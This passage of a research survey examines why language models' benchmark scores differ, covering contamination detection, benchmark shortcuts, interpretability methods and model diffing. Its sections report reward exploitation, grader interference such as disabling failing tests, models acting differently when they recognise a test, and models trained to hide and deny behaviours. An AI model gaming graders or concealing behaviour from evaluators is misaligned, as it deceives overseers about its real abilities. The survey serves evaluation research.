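On the original questions, the internal method does worse than perplexity on both measures, but it catches more of the reworded ones, which are harder and more important to detect. However, the contaminated questions came from MATH500 and older AIME competitions, and the clean ones from AIME 2025, MinervaMath and LiveMathBench, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell the benchmarks apart. Rewording a question does not change its subject or difficulty. Early commitment could also indicate an easy question.

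A second experiment avoids this problem because it uses the same questions before and after contamination. He and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a set of test questions for 32 passes, using LoRA adapters of different sizes, and ran the fixed detector before and after. It flagged 2.2% of the questions before fine-tuning. Afterwards it flagged 14.9% with the smallest adapter and 45.1% with the largest. Even with the largest adapter, the detector missed more than half of the questions, although the model could complete 78.5% of them word for word.

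*RN-F* (2025) uses a different internal signal, the change in each layer's activations when the model runs with less precise numbers. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) points out a further difficulty with reasoning models. Their developers may train on long solutions that they never publish, so any detector has only the questions and final answers.

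Braun tested how easily differences between two sets of text can distort a contamination probe's results. WikiMIA, a common test for such detectors, uses older Wikipedia articles as examples of text in the model's training data and newer ones as examples of text outside it. A classifier using only the text separated the two sets with about 86% accuracy, so a probe that succeeds on WikiMIA may have detected only the change in topics. Subtracting the text-only classifier's accuracy from the probe's does not solve the problem. In simulations without any contamination, the false alarm rate ranged from 3% to 99%, depending on how many features the text-only classifier used.

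The cleanest available test uses a model with 1.4 billion parameters whose developers inserted a random subset of PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, into its training data. Because the subset was random, the included and omitted questions should differ only in whether the model saw them. Braun ran four tests, on items that appeared 7 or 50 times, with probes that read either the question alone (about 7 words) or the full record (about 44 words). None gave a reliable result. For full records that appeared 7 times, the p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 once the calculation included the uncertainty of the correction for surface differences. An earlier probe by Liu and colleagues also did little better than chance on similar models, with AUCs of 0.54 for questions seen once and 0.52 for those seen twice.

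These detectors work on one model at a time, so they could help explain a score gap between unrelated models if the weights of both are available. The layer-19 probe of Yan and colleagues should first pass the check that WikiMIA failed. If a classifier given only the question text can predict which questions the probe flags, the probe may be detecting the style of MATH500 rather than the model's memory of it.

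## Can internal analysis detect other benchmark shortcuts?

A benchmark-specific shortcut lets a model score well on one test without the ability the test was designed to measure and without memorised answers. For example, if the right option in a multiple-choice test is usually the longest, a model can do well by always picking the longest option. Contamination detectors would miss this because the model hasn't memorised anything. Most evidence for shortcuts comes from changing the test and seeing whether the score changes. Researchers have rarely looked for the cause inside the model.

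### Choosing an answer without the question

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to pick the right answer from the options alone, without seeing the question. They trained it on each benchmark's training set, or on half of the test set if the benchmark had no training set, and tested it on other questions.

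| Benchmark | Random guessing | Options alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question instead of four. A language model wrote the extra wrong options, which may have made them easier to tell from the right answer. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag that other researchers selected to make this shortcut harder, but the classifier did even better on GoldenSwag (87%) than on HellaSwag.

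These figures measure how much a model can score by using the shortcut, not how much the shortcut contributes to a particular model's score. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, and a model that is also given the question may not use the shortcut at all.

Removing the answer options changes how models rank. Chandak and colleagues selected questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond that have one clear answer without the options. They gave 17 models the questions alone and had another language model compare each answer with the reference answer. Scores on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20%. A distilled 70-billion-parameter Llama model dropped in the MMLU-Pro ranking, while small commercial chat models such as GPT-4.1 Nano rose. The shortcut may not be the main reason for these changes, because options also help models that work out the answer.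 Models often solved the question first and tried again if their answer was not among the options.

This evidence is all behavioural. Wiegreffe and colleagues traced how a model produces its answer letter, but with the question present. A good first step would be to delete the question and check whether the model still produces the signal that Wong and colleagues found after each option, which marks the option as right or wrong.

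### Practice on the type of task

Practising a type of task can raise a score even if no practice question appears on the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied this in 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is a model's accuracy, C is the amount of computation in its pretraining, r is the score from random guessing, and c is the value of log C at which scores start to rise above r. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation.

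The newer models' lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, and the lead fell to 0.5 points on both benchmarks. They also created such a gap on purpose by fine-tuning only the older models, which then led their unchanged originals by 8.6 and 22.3 points. Fine-tuning both groups reduced this gap to 0.6 points.

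Another experiment makes memorised answers an unlikely cause. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag usually don't show the model a list of options, and its answer is taken to be the option it gives the highest probability. Newer models had no significant lead over older ones in this format. When the researchers listed the options with letters, as in MMLU, newer models had a large lead on the same questions. Some of the practice may have taught them to match options to letters.

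Fine-tuning on 600,000 mathematics problems may also teach the models mathematics, so equal scores afterwards do not prove that they were equally able before. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) uses much less outside material. It trains a model with RL on one solved example and then on the benchmark's own questions without the answer key. The model writes 32 answers to each question and receives a reward for each one that matches the most common answer.

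They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and several versions that others had fine-tuned for reasoning. The fine-tuned versions' average lead of 27 points in published results almost vanished. The version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept a clear advantage, so it seems to have learned more than the task type. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the RL-trained version's lead on MATH500 shrank from 49.4 points to 5.8. The method also made rankings more consistent across a wider set of open-weight models, raising the rank correlation between GSM8K and MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, from 0.58 to 0.91.

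Familiarity with the task is only part of what changed. The Llama base model started at 0.6%, which suggests that the grader could parse few of its answers. On MathQA, the grader accepted only an exact match in the final box or, if there was no box, on the first line. Some of the early differences therefore probably came from answer format, which Lyu found accounted for most of an apparent gain from RL. The 27-point lead also depends on published scores, and Hochlehnert and colleagues measured a much higher score for this Qwen base model than other papers reported.

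RL on the test questions could teach some skill too. When Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH500, they did almost as well on the other half. The models had evidently not just fitted particular questions, and they might have become better at mathematics.

### Recognising a code repository

SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from well-known open-source projects, such as the web framework Django. A model that knows how Django arranges its files can go straight to the faulty file, while other models have to search for it.

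*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces software that disguises a repository but keeps the bug and the tests. It rewords the bug report, renames files, classes and functions ("QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite"), reorders code within files and rewrites the code near the bug.

| Model | Original | Disguised | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 |
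| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage) | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 |

Renaming alone lowered the first three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the bug report lowered them by at most 2.0. More than 80% of the extra actions in the disguised repositories were for exploring the code. In one Django task, the agent needed 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, and submitted the same fix both times.

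With the disguise, GPT-5.1 scored higher than GPT-5.4-mini, but by only 0.6 points, or three tasks, so this reversal could easily be chance. DeepSeek's lead over GPT-5.4-mini grew from 26.0 points to 31.2. Correcting for a shortcut can widen a gap if the weaker model relied on it more.

Lost familiarity may not explain the whole drop. Even a newcomer can infer what the code does from a name like "QuerySet", and its substitute may be misleading. To check whether the disguise makes tasks harder in general, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 issues newer than the model. It solved 19 (17.3%) both with and without the disguise. This is weak evidence that the disguise adds no difficulty, because the same relative drop as on SWE-bench Verified would have meant only four or five fewer solved issues.

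Memorised fixes could also contribute to the lost marks. In a separate experiment, experts revealed each bug report piece by piece to models that could not see the repository. Every model produced details of the real fix or its tests on more than 18% of the tasks. If the disguise stops a model from recalling a fix, the marks it loses came from a memorised answer rather than familiarity with the code.

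The effect also appears on SWE-QA, a benchmark in which models only answer questions about a repository. The disguise increased DeepSeek's lead over GPT-5.4-mini there from 2.6 points to 6.7. *Code-QA-Bench* (2026) removes a repository's documentation instead, because models are especially likely to have memorised it.

None of these experiments examined a model's internals, and the GPT and Gemini models are closed. With an open model, researchers could suppress features that respond to Django's names and see whether the agent starts to search as it does in a disguised repository.

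### Exploiting the grader

A model can also earn marks by interfering with grading. It might disable a failing test, or give several answers at once so that a language model grader may accept one. Chandak and colleagues mention the risk of multiple answers for their own grading method but did not test it.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) studies agents on machine-learning tasks that contain planted, optional shortcuts. It also discusses a shortcut that requires no direct access to the test data, in which an agent submits to the same hidden test many times and learns something from each score. If the agent submits 20 equally good programs whose scores vary independently with a standard error of 2 points, the best score will on average be almost 4 points above the programs' true level.

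Wang and Heckel saw a clear case of reward exploitation during training. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on medical cases without the solved example, rewarding it only for agreeing with its own majority answer. The model came to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses, which earned nearly the full reward, but its accuracy was only 25%. The exploit was visible in the benchmark score because the grader used the real diagnoses. If the model had exploited a flaw in the benchmark's own grader, its score would have gone up.

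These studies do not identify the mechanism behind such behaviour. Planted shortcuts would suit an internal study because researchers know which runs used them. They could train a probe to separate these runs from the others, suppress the direction it finds, and measure how much the score drops.

### Removing "shortcut neurons"

The most direct internal evidence concerns training on a type of task. In *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis*, Zhu, Tu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned some copies of LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B on half of the GSM8K test set, and others only on GSM8K's official training set or unrelated material.

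They first looked for neurons whose activations differed most between a contaminated copy and a clean one. They then patched groups of neurons with the base model's activations at every step of the answer, and scored each group by

C = (fall in the contaminated copy's accuracy) + 1 − (fall in the clean copy's accuracy)

A high score means that the patch lowers the contaminated copy's performance but has little effect on the clean copy's. Patching the 5,000 highest-ranked neurons, about 1.4% of those in LLaMA2-7B, was enough to lower the contaminated copy's performance to roughly the clean copy's level. The table shows the effect on GSM8K.

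| Extra training of LLaMA2-7B | Before patching | After patching |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| General instructions | 20.2% | 21.5% |
| MATH | 19.5% | 19.0% |
| GSM8K training set | 35.0% | 28.5% |
| Half of the GSM8K test set, five times | 80.0% | 30.2% |

The patch reduced the gap between the last two copies from 45.0 points to 1.7, mostly by removing the benefit of memorised answers. The copy trained on the GSM8K training set is more relevant to shortcuts, because it had seen no test answers. With the patch, it lost 6.5 of the 16.5 points it had gained over the base model, or 39%. The equivalent Mistral-7B copy lost 4.3 of 9.6 points, or 45%.

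The patch does not seem to have removed real mathematical skill, since the same LLaMA copy's scores rose on two other benchmarks. With the patch, its score went from 39.9% to 45.2% on MAWPS, another set of word problems, and from 51.8% to 53.4% on MMLU.

Zhu and colleagues chose neurons that lowered a contaminated copy's score when patched, which explains some of the success on GSM8K. But patching the same neurons also cut the accuracy of a copy trained on MAWPS test questions from 83.2% to 38.5%.

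A bigger weakness is that nobody knows what these neurons compute. Patching in the base model's activations undoes whatever fine-tuning changed in the neurons, whether that was a reasoning shortcut or just a habit of formatting answers. The neurons also differ greatly between architectures, so researchers have to find them again for each one. Researchers could then correct two unrelated models separately, each with activations from its own base model, and compare the results.

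### Recognising a test

Two models may also score differently because one of them recognises that it is taking a test. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), this can bias a result in either direction. A model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it infers that its actions have no real consequences.

Probes appear to detect when a model recognizes that it is being tested. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), a probe separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random probes and 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length. But test prompts usually share a layout, and *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) warns that such probes may detect that layout instead. That study covered only one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

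Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found the same problem when they asked models directly. Of 37 open-weight models, 24 could tell test conversations from real ones better than chance, and the best had an AUC of 0.714. On prompts where layout and purpose varied independently, the best AUC was 0.622. Probes on ten Gemma models reached 0.63 to 0.75 on these prompts at each model's best layer, but the averages over all layers were between 0.46 and 0.60, so picking the best layer probably inflated the results.

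Nayan and colleagues also tested how changing this signal affects a benchmark score. They computed a steering vector from test and ordinary prompts and added it at three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On 200 harmful requests from the safety benchmark HarmBench, this moved the share of successful attacks by 7.5 percentage points, or 15 requests, in either direction. Random vectors had no such effect.

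Steering towards "test" made the model comply with more harmful requests, but telling 35 models that a grader would assess their responses lowered average compliance by 4.8 points. The steering direction may therefore represent something other than an expectation of being graded.

A shift of 7.5 points could account for many gaps on safety benchmarks, but the result may not apply to mathematics or coding, because HarmBench measures willingness to help with harmful requests. Recognizing a test may also affect scores less when nobody amplifies that recognition. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also cites an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently during tests, then changed its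 activations to make it act as it would with real users.

### Shortcut or ability?

Internal analysis can show how a model reaches an answer, but whether that method is legitimate depends on what the test is meant to measure. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) describes a model that was shown only the four answer options: a glass bottle, a metal can, a plastic bottle and an apple core. It guessed that the question was which item is most likely to be biodegradable, and chose the apple core. Annotators agreed that its guess matched the real question. On a science test, this method bypasses reading the question, but on a test of inference from limited clues, it would be the skill being tested.

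Similarly, a company that maintains Django would want a model that already knows the code, but that knowledge doesn't help a company with private code. The same features and weights would produce the score in both cases.

Researchers have treated practice on similar questions in opposite ways. Zhu and colleagues regard part of the gain from GSM8K's training set as unfair and try to remove it with a patch, which estimates how models would compare without practice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider practice on the test task acceptable, or at least unavoidable, so they fine-tune every model on the task and compare them afterward. The two corrections could leave different gaps between the same two models, and which gap matters depends on whether the user can train the model before using it.

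## How reliable are these attributions, and do they beat simpler comparisons?

An internal explanation of a score gap can look convincing and still be wrong. Researchers can check one with four tests:

1. Compare a model with an identical copy of itself. The method should find no difference.
2. Plant a known difference between two models. The method should find it.
3. Replace the proposed cause with something random of the same size. The effect should disappear.
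4. Apply the explanation to questions that played no part in finding it. It should still hold.

The table collects results for methods that use the models' internals. All of the pairs share an ancestor.

| Test | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identical models | Delta-Crosscoder (Kassem and colleagues) | No latent indicated a difference |
| Planted difference | Delta-Crosscoder | Found in 10 of 10 models |
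| Planted difference | Patching shortcut neurons (Zhu and colleagues) | A gap created by training on test questions fell from 45.0 points to 1.7 |
| Random control | Category vectors (Venhoff and colleagues) | Random directions pushed the score below the base model's |
| Random control | Largest difference directions (Todd and colleagues) | These recovered 99% of the gap, and random directions 2% |
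| Fresh questions | Category vectors, RL-trained models | Recovered 73.5% of the gap on average on 1,000 further problems |
| Fresh questions | Layer transplants (Lee and colleagues) | Layers chosen on 87 problems added 4.2 and 5.1 points on two AIME sets |

Few methods have undergone all four tests. The last test, in this form, is also easier than it could be, because it requires only a higher total score on new questions and does not check whether the explanation predicts which questions the stronger model wins.

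### Planted differences

The second test is strictest in simulations, where researchers know every right answer. Jiralerspong and Bricken built activations for two artificial models from 2,048 concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. They scrambled the second model's directions to imitate a different architecture. Their crosscoder reserves some latents for each model. It outperformed a standard crosscoder most clearly when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts, as is probably the case in real models. Its false positives included shared concepts that it assigned to one model and latents that matched no concept.

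All the crosscoders learned the exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones, so stopping training early could miss a real difference. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept extra false positives because a safety auditor would rather check a false alarm than miss a danger. Someone explaining a score gap already has too many candidate explanations, and may prefer fewer false positives even if that means missing some real differences.

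Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, planted differences on a much larger scale. They fine-tuned 4,760 copies of Qwen3-4B, each to bring up its own secret topic, such as basketball, when a prompt began with a trigger code. Using 4,660 copies, they trained a single LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tuned copy name its topic when asked. On the other 100, the answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic. When another language model instead guessed each topic from the copy's replies to 20 ordinary questions without the trigger, its guesses scored 1.38.

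The adapter did not work on other kinds of change. It scored 1.25 on models that had learned a news story, while an adapter trained on such models scored 4.22. Another adapter, trained to report the three-digit trigger code instead of the topic, got none of 100 right for any of the five models tested. To explain score gaps this way, researchers would need many pairs of models whose gaps have known causes, and real gaps might still differ too much from the training examples.

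### Interventions that work for the wrong reason

Comparing selected neurons with random ones rules out the possibility that any disturbance would have the same effect, but not much more. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B ten two-option questions about capital cities and measured the margin, the logit of the right option minus that of the wrong one. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons, mainly by how much zeroing them reduced this margin. Zeroing all 12 cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. The selected neurons had a similar effect on ten new questions.

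Replacing these neurons' activations with those from other capital questions left the margin almost unchanged, so the effect of zeroing them does not show that they retrieve capitals. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so zeroing them removed a constant signal that the model depends on, with no sign that it removed information about any particular city.

Researchers could check patches between models in a similar way. Suppose copying activations from model B into model A raises A's score from 70% to 73%. Researchers could repeat the patch with B's activations from a different question. If A's score still rises to 73%, the patch probably changes something general, such as the form of the answer or whether A works step by step. If the score falls, the result is harder to interpret, because information from the wrong question can itself lower the score.

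Interventions can also put a network into a state it never reaches in normal use. Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts in two ways, by adding random noise to the key words and by swapping them for similar words. In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the most important MLP layers looked two to five times more important with noise than with swaps. In another test, noise made an attention head appear to harm a task that earlier work had shown it to help. For this reason, Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words. Patches between models carry a similar risk, since the donor model's activations may be unlike any the receiving model normally produces.

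### Why shares of a gap need not add up

Suppose the weaker model scores 40 and the stronger one 70, and researchers have found two causes of the gap. Adding cause A alone raises the weaker model's score to 50, adding cause B alone raises it to 45, and adding both raises it to 70.

Together, A and B explain the whole 30-point gap. Separately, they add 10 and 5 points, and the other 15 appear only when both are present. For example, A might correct the model's calculations while B makes it state an answer before it runs out of tokens, and neither helps much without the other.

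If removing a cause exactly reverses adding it, the stronger model falls to 45 without A and to 50 without B. These losses of 25 and 20 points add up to 45, or 150% of the gap. The same two causes therefore explain 50% of the gap when added to the weaker model and 150% when removed from the stronger one.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, makes the shares add up. It adds the causes one at a time, records how much each one contributes, and averages over every possible order:

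| Order | Points from A | Points from B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 50 − 40 = 10 | 70 − 50 = 20 |
| B first, then A | 70 − 45 = 25 | 45 − 40 = 5 |
| **Average** | **17.5** | **12.5** |

The shares now sum to 30 only because the rule guarantees it. With two causes, the Shapley value splits the 15 joint points equally. Splitting them in proportion to the separate effects would give A 20 points and B 10. No experiment can show which split is right, because those points come from the two causes combined. The four scores (40, 45, 50 and 70) are therefore more informative than any single pair of shares.

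Testing every combination of causes soon requires a lot of computation, since ten causes would take 1,024 runs of the benchmark. In the second experiment, Yavuz could test all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons because each test needed only one predicted token. The experiment used two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar", where the model first has to identify the main character, Simba. Yavuz copied in the neurons' activations from a simpler question whose answer is "Simba", and this made the model favour "Simba" over "Scar".

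Across three models, a typical subset of neurons had about 80% of the effect predicted by adding up the neurons' separate effects. Shares based on single neurons would therefore sum to more than the total effect, whereas adding A and B separately in the example gives less than the total. Few pairs of neurons interacted strongly.

Scores may be less additive than these margins, because a question counts as correct only when the right answer's logit is higher than all the others. If that takes an increase of 3, and A and B each add 2, neither changes the grade alone, but together they do.

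### Several circuits for one behaviour

A cause that passes every test may not be the only one that would. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. Many different circuits computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network, and each allowed several interpretations. They also tested two different algorithms as descriptions of the network, and both passed the causal tests perfectly.

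Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the available ones predict and control behaviour well. That standard is reasonable for raising a score, but less satisfactory for deciding whether the score reflects ability or memory, because two explanations could give the same predictions on every tested question even if one attributes the score to ability and the other to memory.

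Yavuz found alternative explanations in full-sized language models too. Patching all 12 neurons changed which answer the model favoured in 28 of 32 cases, and patching random neurons never did. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's initial margin was small, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was larger. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirmation. If it holds, alternative explanations may be most common on the questions that create score gaps, since at least one of the models is often unsure about them.

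In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) reach the more reassuring conclusion that circuits with different structures carried out the same computation and could replace one another. They studied a copying task in five Pythia models and varied how common the copied words were in the training data. An automatic search that removes unimportant connections produced 75 circuits. The circuits for common and rare words looked different, but connections found with one group of words also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

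They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference, by training small transformers to follow one cue by copying from the prompt and another by recalling a memorised pair. The tests found the difference in six models where separate experiments had confirmed that copying and recall used different components. This control is particularly relevant to score gaps because it separates using the prompt from recalling a stored answer, although in a far simpler setting than a benchmark.

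*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied eight choices that a researcher has to make, including the measure of success, the size of the circuit and the method of removing components. The resulting circuits were more alike than random circuits of the same size, with an instability of 0.27 compared with 0.42, but their functions agreed hardly more than chance would predict. Changing the method may therefore produce circuits that really differ, even if changing the wording of the prompts does not.

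*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that a component's importance varies from one prompt to another even when researchers calculate it exactly, so more precise measurements alone would not solve the problem. Averaging over a limited set of prompts and then applying a cut-off turns small variations into different circuits. Two later methods reduce the instability. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces a search whose circuits differ less between samples of the same data and are no less faithful to the model. *CIRCUS* (2026) repeats the circuit search under many settings and keeps the connections that recur, but its tests cover only short factual prompts in models with 1 to 2 billion parameters.

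Repeated searches in one model would also provide a baseline for comparing two models. A difference between the two models' circuits is informative only if it is larger than the difference between circuits found by two searches in the same model.

### Features that change with the random seed

Every SAE starts training from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the seed. They matched the latents of two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if the two directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared. Many of the others were still easy to interpret, so a sensible label does not show that a latent would reappear with a different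 seed.

These results imply that separate SAEs could fail the identical-models test badly. If two SAEs were trained with different seeds, each on one of two identical copies of Llama, about 70% of the latents would seem to belong to only one copy. Crosscoders avoid this error by learning a single dictionary from both models, though they have artefacts of their own.

Smaller SAEs are more reproducible, with higher overlap between training runs, but they give coarser explanations. Venhoff and colleagues measured 93% overlap for an SAE with only 15 latents. Paulo and Belrose used the same procedure on a much smaller model and found 42% overlap for an SAE with 32,768 latents.

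Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, argue that the unstable latents matter less than their number suggests. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, and the average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Removing stable latents damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents also covered a similar region of activation space in every run, so the SAEs seem to divide that region differently. Collecting stable latents from several runs produced a more reproducible SAE that reconstructed the activations almost as well.

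This is encouraging for explanations based on stable latents, but the unstable ones often responded to punctuation, formatting and word fragments. If a score gap comes from how a model writes its answers, its cause could be among the latents that are hardest to reproduce.

### Benchmarks for the methods themselves

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, created a benchmark for interpretability methods. It covers four language models and four tasks, including arithmetic and the ARC science questions. One part tests how well a method finds the circuit for a task. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

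f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is a difference between two logits, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component disabled. The formula works like the gap recovered, with the full model as the ceiling and the disabled model as the floor. To avoid rewarding a lucky choice of circuit size, *MIB* measures faithfulness at ten sizes and combines the results. It also includes a model trained to contain a known circuit, so researchers can check whether a method finds the right connections.

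The second part tests whether a method can isolate a concept in a model's activations. SAE features did no better than the individual numbers in the activations, and a method trained on labelled examples did best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports improvements on some of the first results, from combining several methods to find circuits and from using non-linear methods to isolate concepts.

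*MIB* evaluates each circuit only by how well it reproduces its own model's behaviour, so it doesn't test explanations of score gaps between models. Llama-3.1 8B scored 79% on ARC-Challenge and Gemma-2 2B scored 59%, but even two perfectly faithful circuits might not show why Llama scored 20 points higher.

Another benchmark, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), compares internal tools directly with prompting. It contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and to deny it when asked. A language model agent investigated each model and listed ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

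| Tools given to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Helper model that writes openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Helper model that makes the target write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Helper model that writes the start of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used only prompts and outputs. Tools that used the models' internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models, but sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group. Each tool was used in 16 investigations of each model, so luck in individual runs is unlikely to explain the large differences, but the tests covered only 14 behaviours.

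Part of the problem was that the agent sometimes ignored useful evidence or failed to separate it from noise. *AuditBench* shows that prompting is a strong alternative to the internal tools, but it doesn't directly test model diffing, because those tools examined the altered model without comparing it with the original.

### Comparing outputs only

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) looks for kinds of text that one model predicts better than another. For every word in a large collection of documents, it makes a list of 768 numbers describing the word in its context, plus the probability each model gave the word. An SAE trained on these lists groups similar words. The method keeps the groups where the two models' probabilities clearly differ, and a language model labels them.

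Tjuatja and Neubig used the method on Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The larger models were better at predicting archaic spellings and dialect, and the chat versions were better at predicting some kinds of dialogue. They also found differences between models that predicted the whole collection almost equally well. But they judged the results mainly by inspection, and a model that predicts a kind of text better does not necessarily answer more questions about it correctly.

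Kempf and colleagues compared two methods that need only the models' responses. In the simpler one, a language model describes how two responses to the same prompt differ, then groups these descriptions into general claims. The other method runs the responses through a third model with an SAE and looks for latents that activate more often on one model's text. They used 1,000 prompts to generate claims with each method and tested the claims on 500 new prompts. They measured how often each claimed difference appeared and, when it did, how often it was in the claimed direction.

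The two methods did about equally well. The simpler one usually gave more general descriptions, such as "uses tables" where the SAE method reported more frequent pipe and hyphen characters. This result is little evidence about the value of looking inside the compared models, because the SAE processed only their responses.

In one test, Kempf and colleagues compared a Qwen model with a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Both methods detected the harmful advice, but only the simpler one detected that the fine-tuned model's responses were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. That difference could easily affect a benchmark score. Both methods failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is female, because the assumption never appeared in its responses to the test prompts.

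A fixed set of prompts may never reveal a rare difference between two models, so Google DeepMind built diffing agents that write their own prompts. An agent sends each prompt to both models, reads up to five responses from each, and decides what to try next. After at most ten rounds, it reports a difference or says it found none.

To test these agents, the researchers used pairs of models whose differences they already knew. When the two models were identical, the agents seldom reported a difference. The researchers then used hidden instructions to make one model behave oddly under certain conditions, for example by replying in French to short prompts. The agents often identified the behaviour but were worse at working out when it occurred. They almost always did better than agents that could question only one model. But they missed the Gemma model's assumption about the user's gender, and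 instead reported side effects of its training, such as shorter answers.

On real models, the agents found differences that could affect scores. When asked about a piece of unformatted code, Gemini 2.5 Flash treated a line break as a space and so missed an indentation error that Gemini 3 Flash caught. A researcher could test whether this contributes to a gap on a coding benchmark by changing the prompts to preserve line breaks and rerunning both models. This would intervene on the proposed cause without requiring either model's weights.

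Comparing outputs can't reveal a difference that the prompts never bring out, such as the topics that Goel and colleagues hid behind a trigger. It also can't show which parts of a network produce a difference. If two models write equally good solutions, the text alone may not show that one had memorised the answer. The methods that summarise differences use language models as judges, which make mistakes, so important findings need a separate check.

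### Closed weights

Researchers often have only a model's outputs to work with. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the weights of their strongest models, so outsiders can't patch these models, train crosscoders on them or probe them. This rules out internal explanations of most gaps between leading models, such as the one between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Even *BehaviorBox* needs the probability of every word in a given text, which a developer may not provide.

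Developers can study their own models. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that Anthropic used model diffing to track how Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned during training to recognise tests. But each developer has only its own weights, so explaining a gap between two developers' models would require them to cooperate or give a third party access to both.
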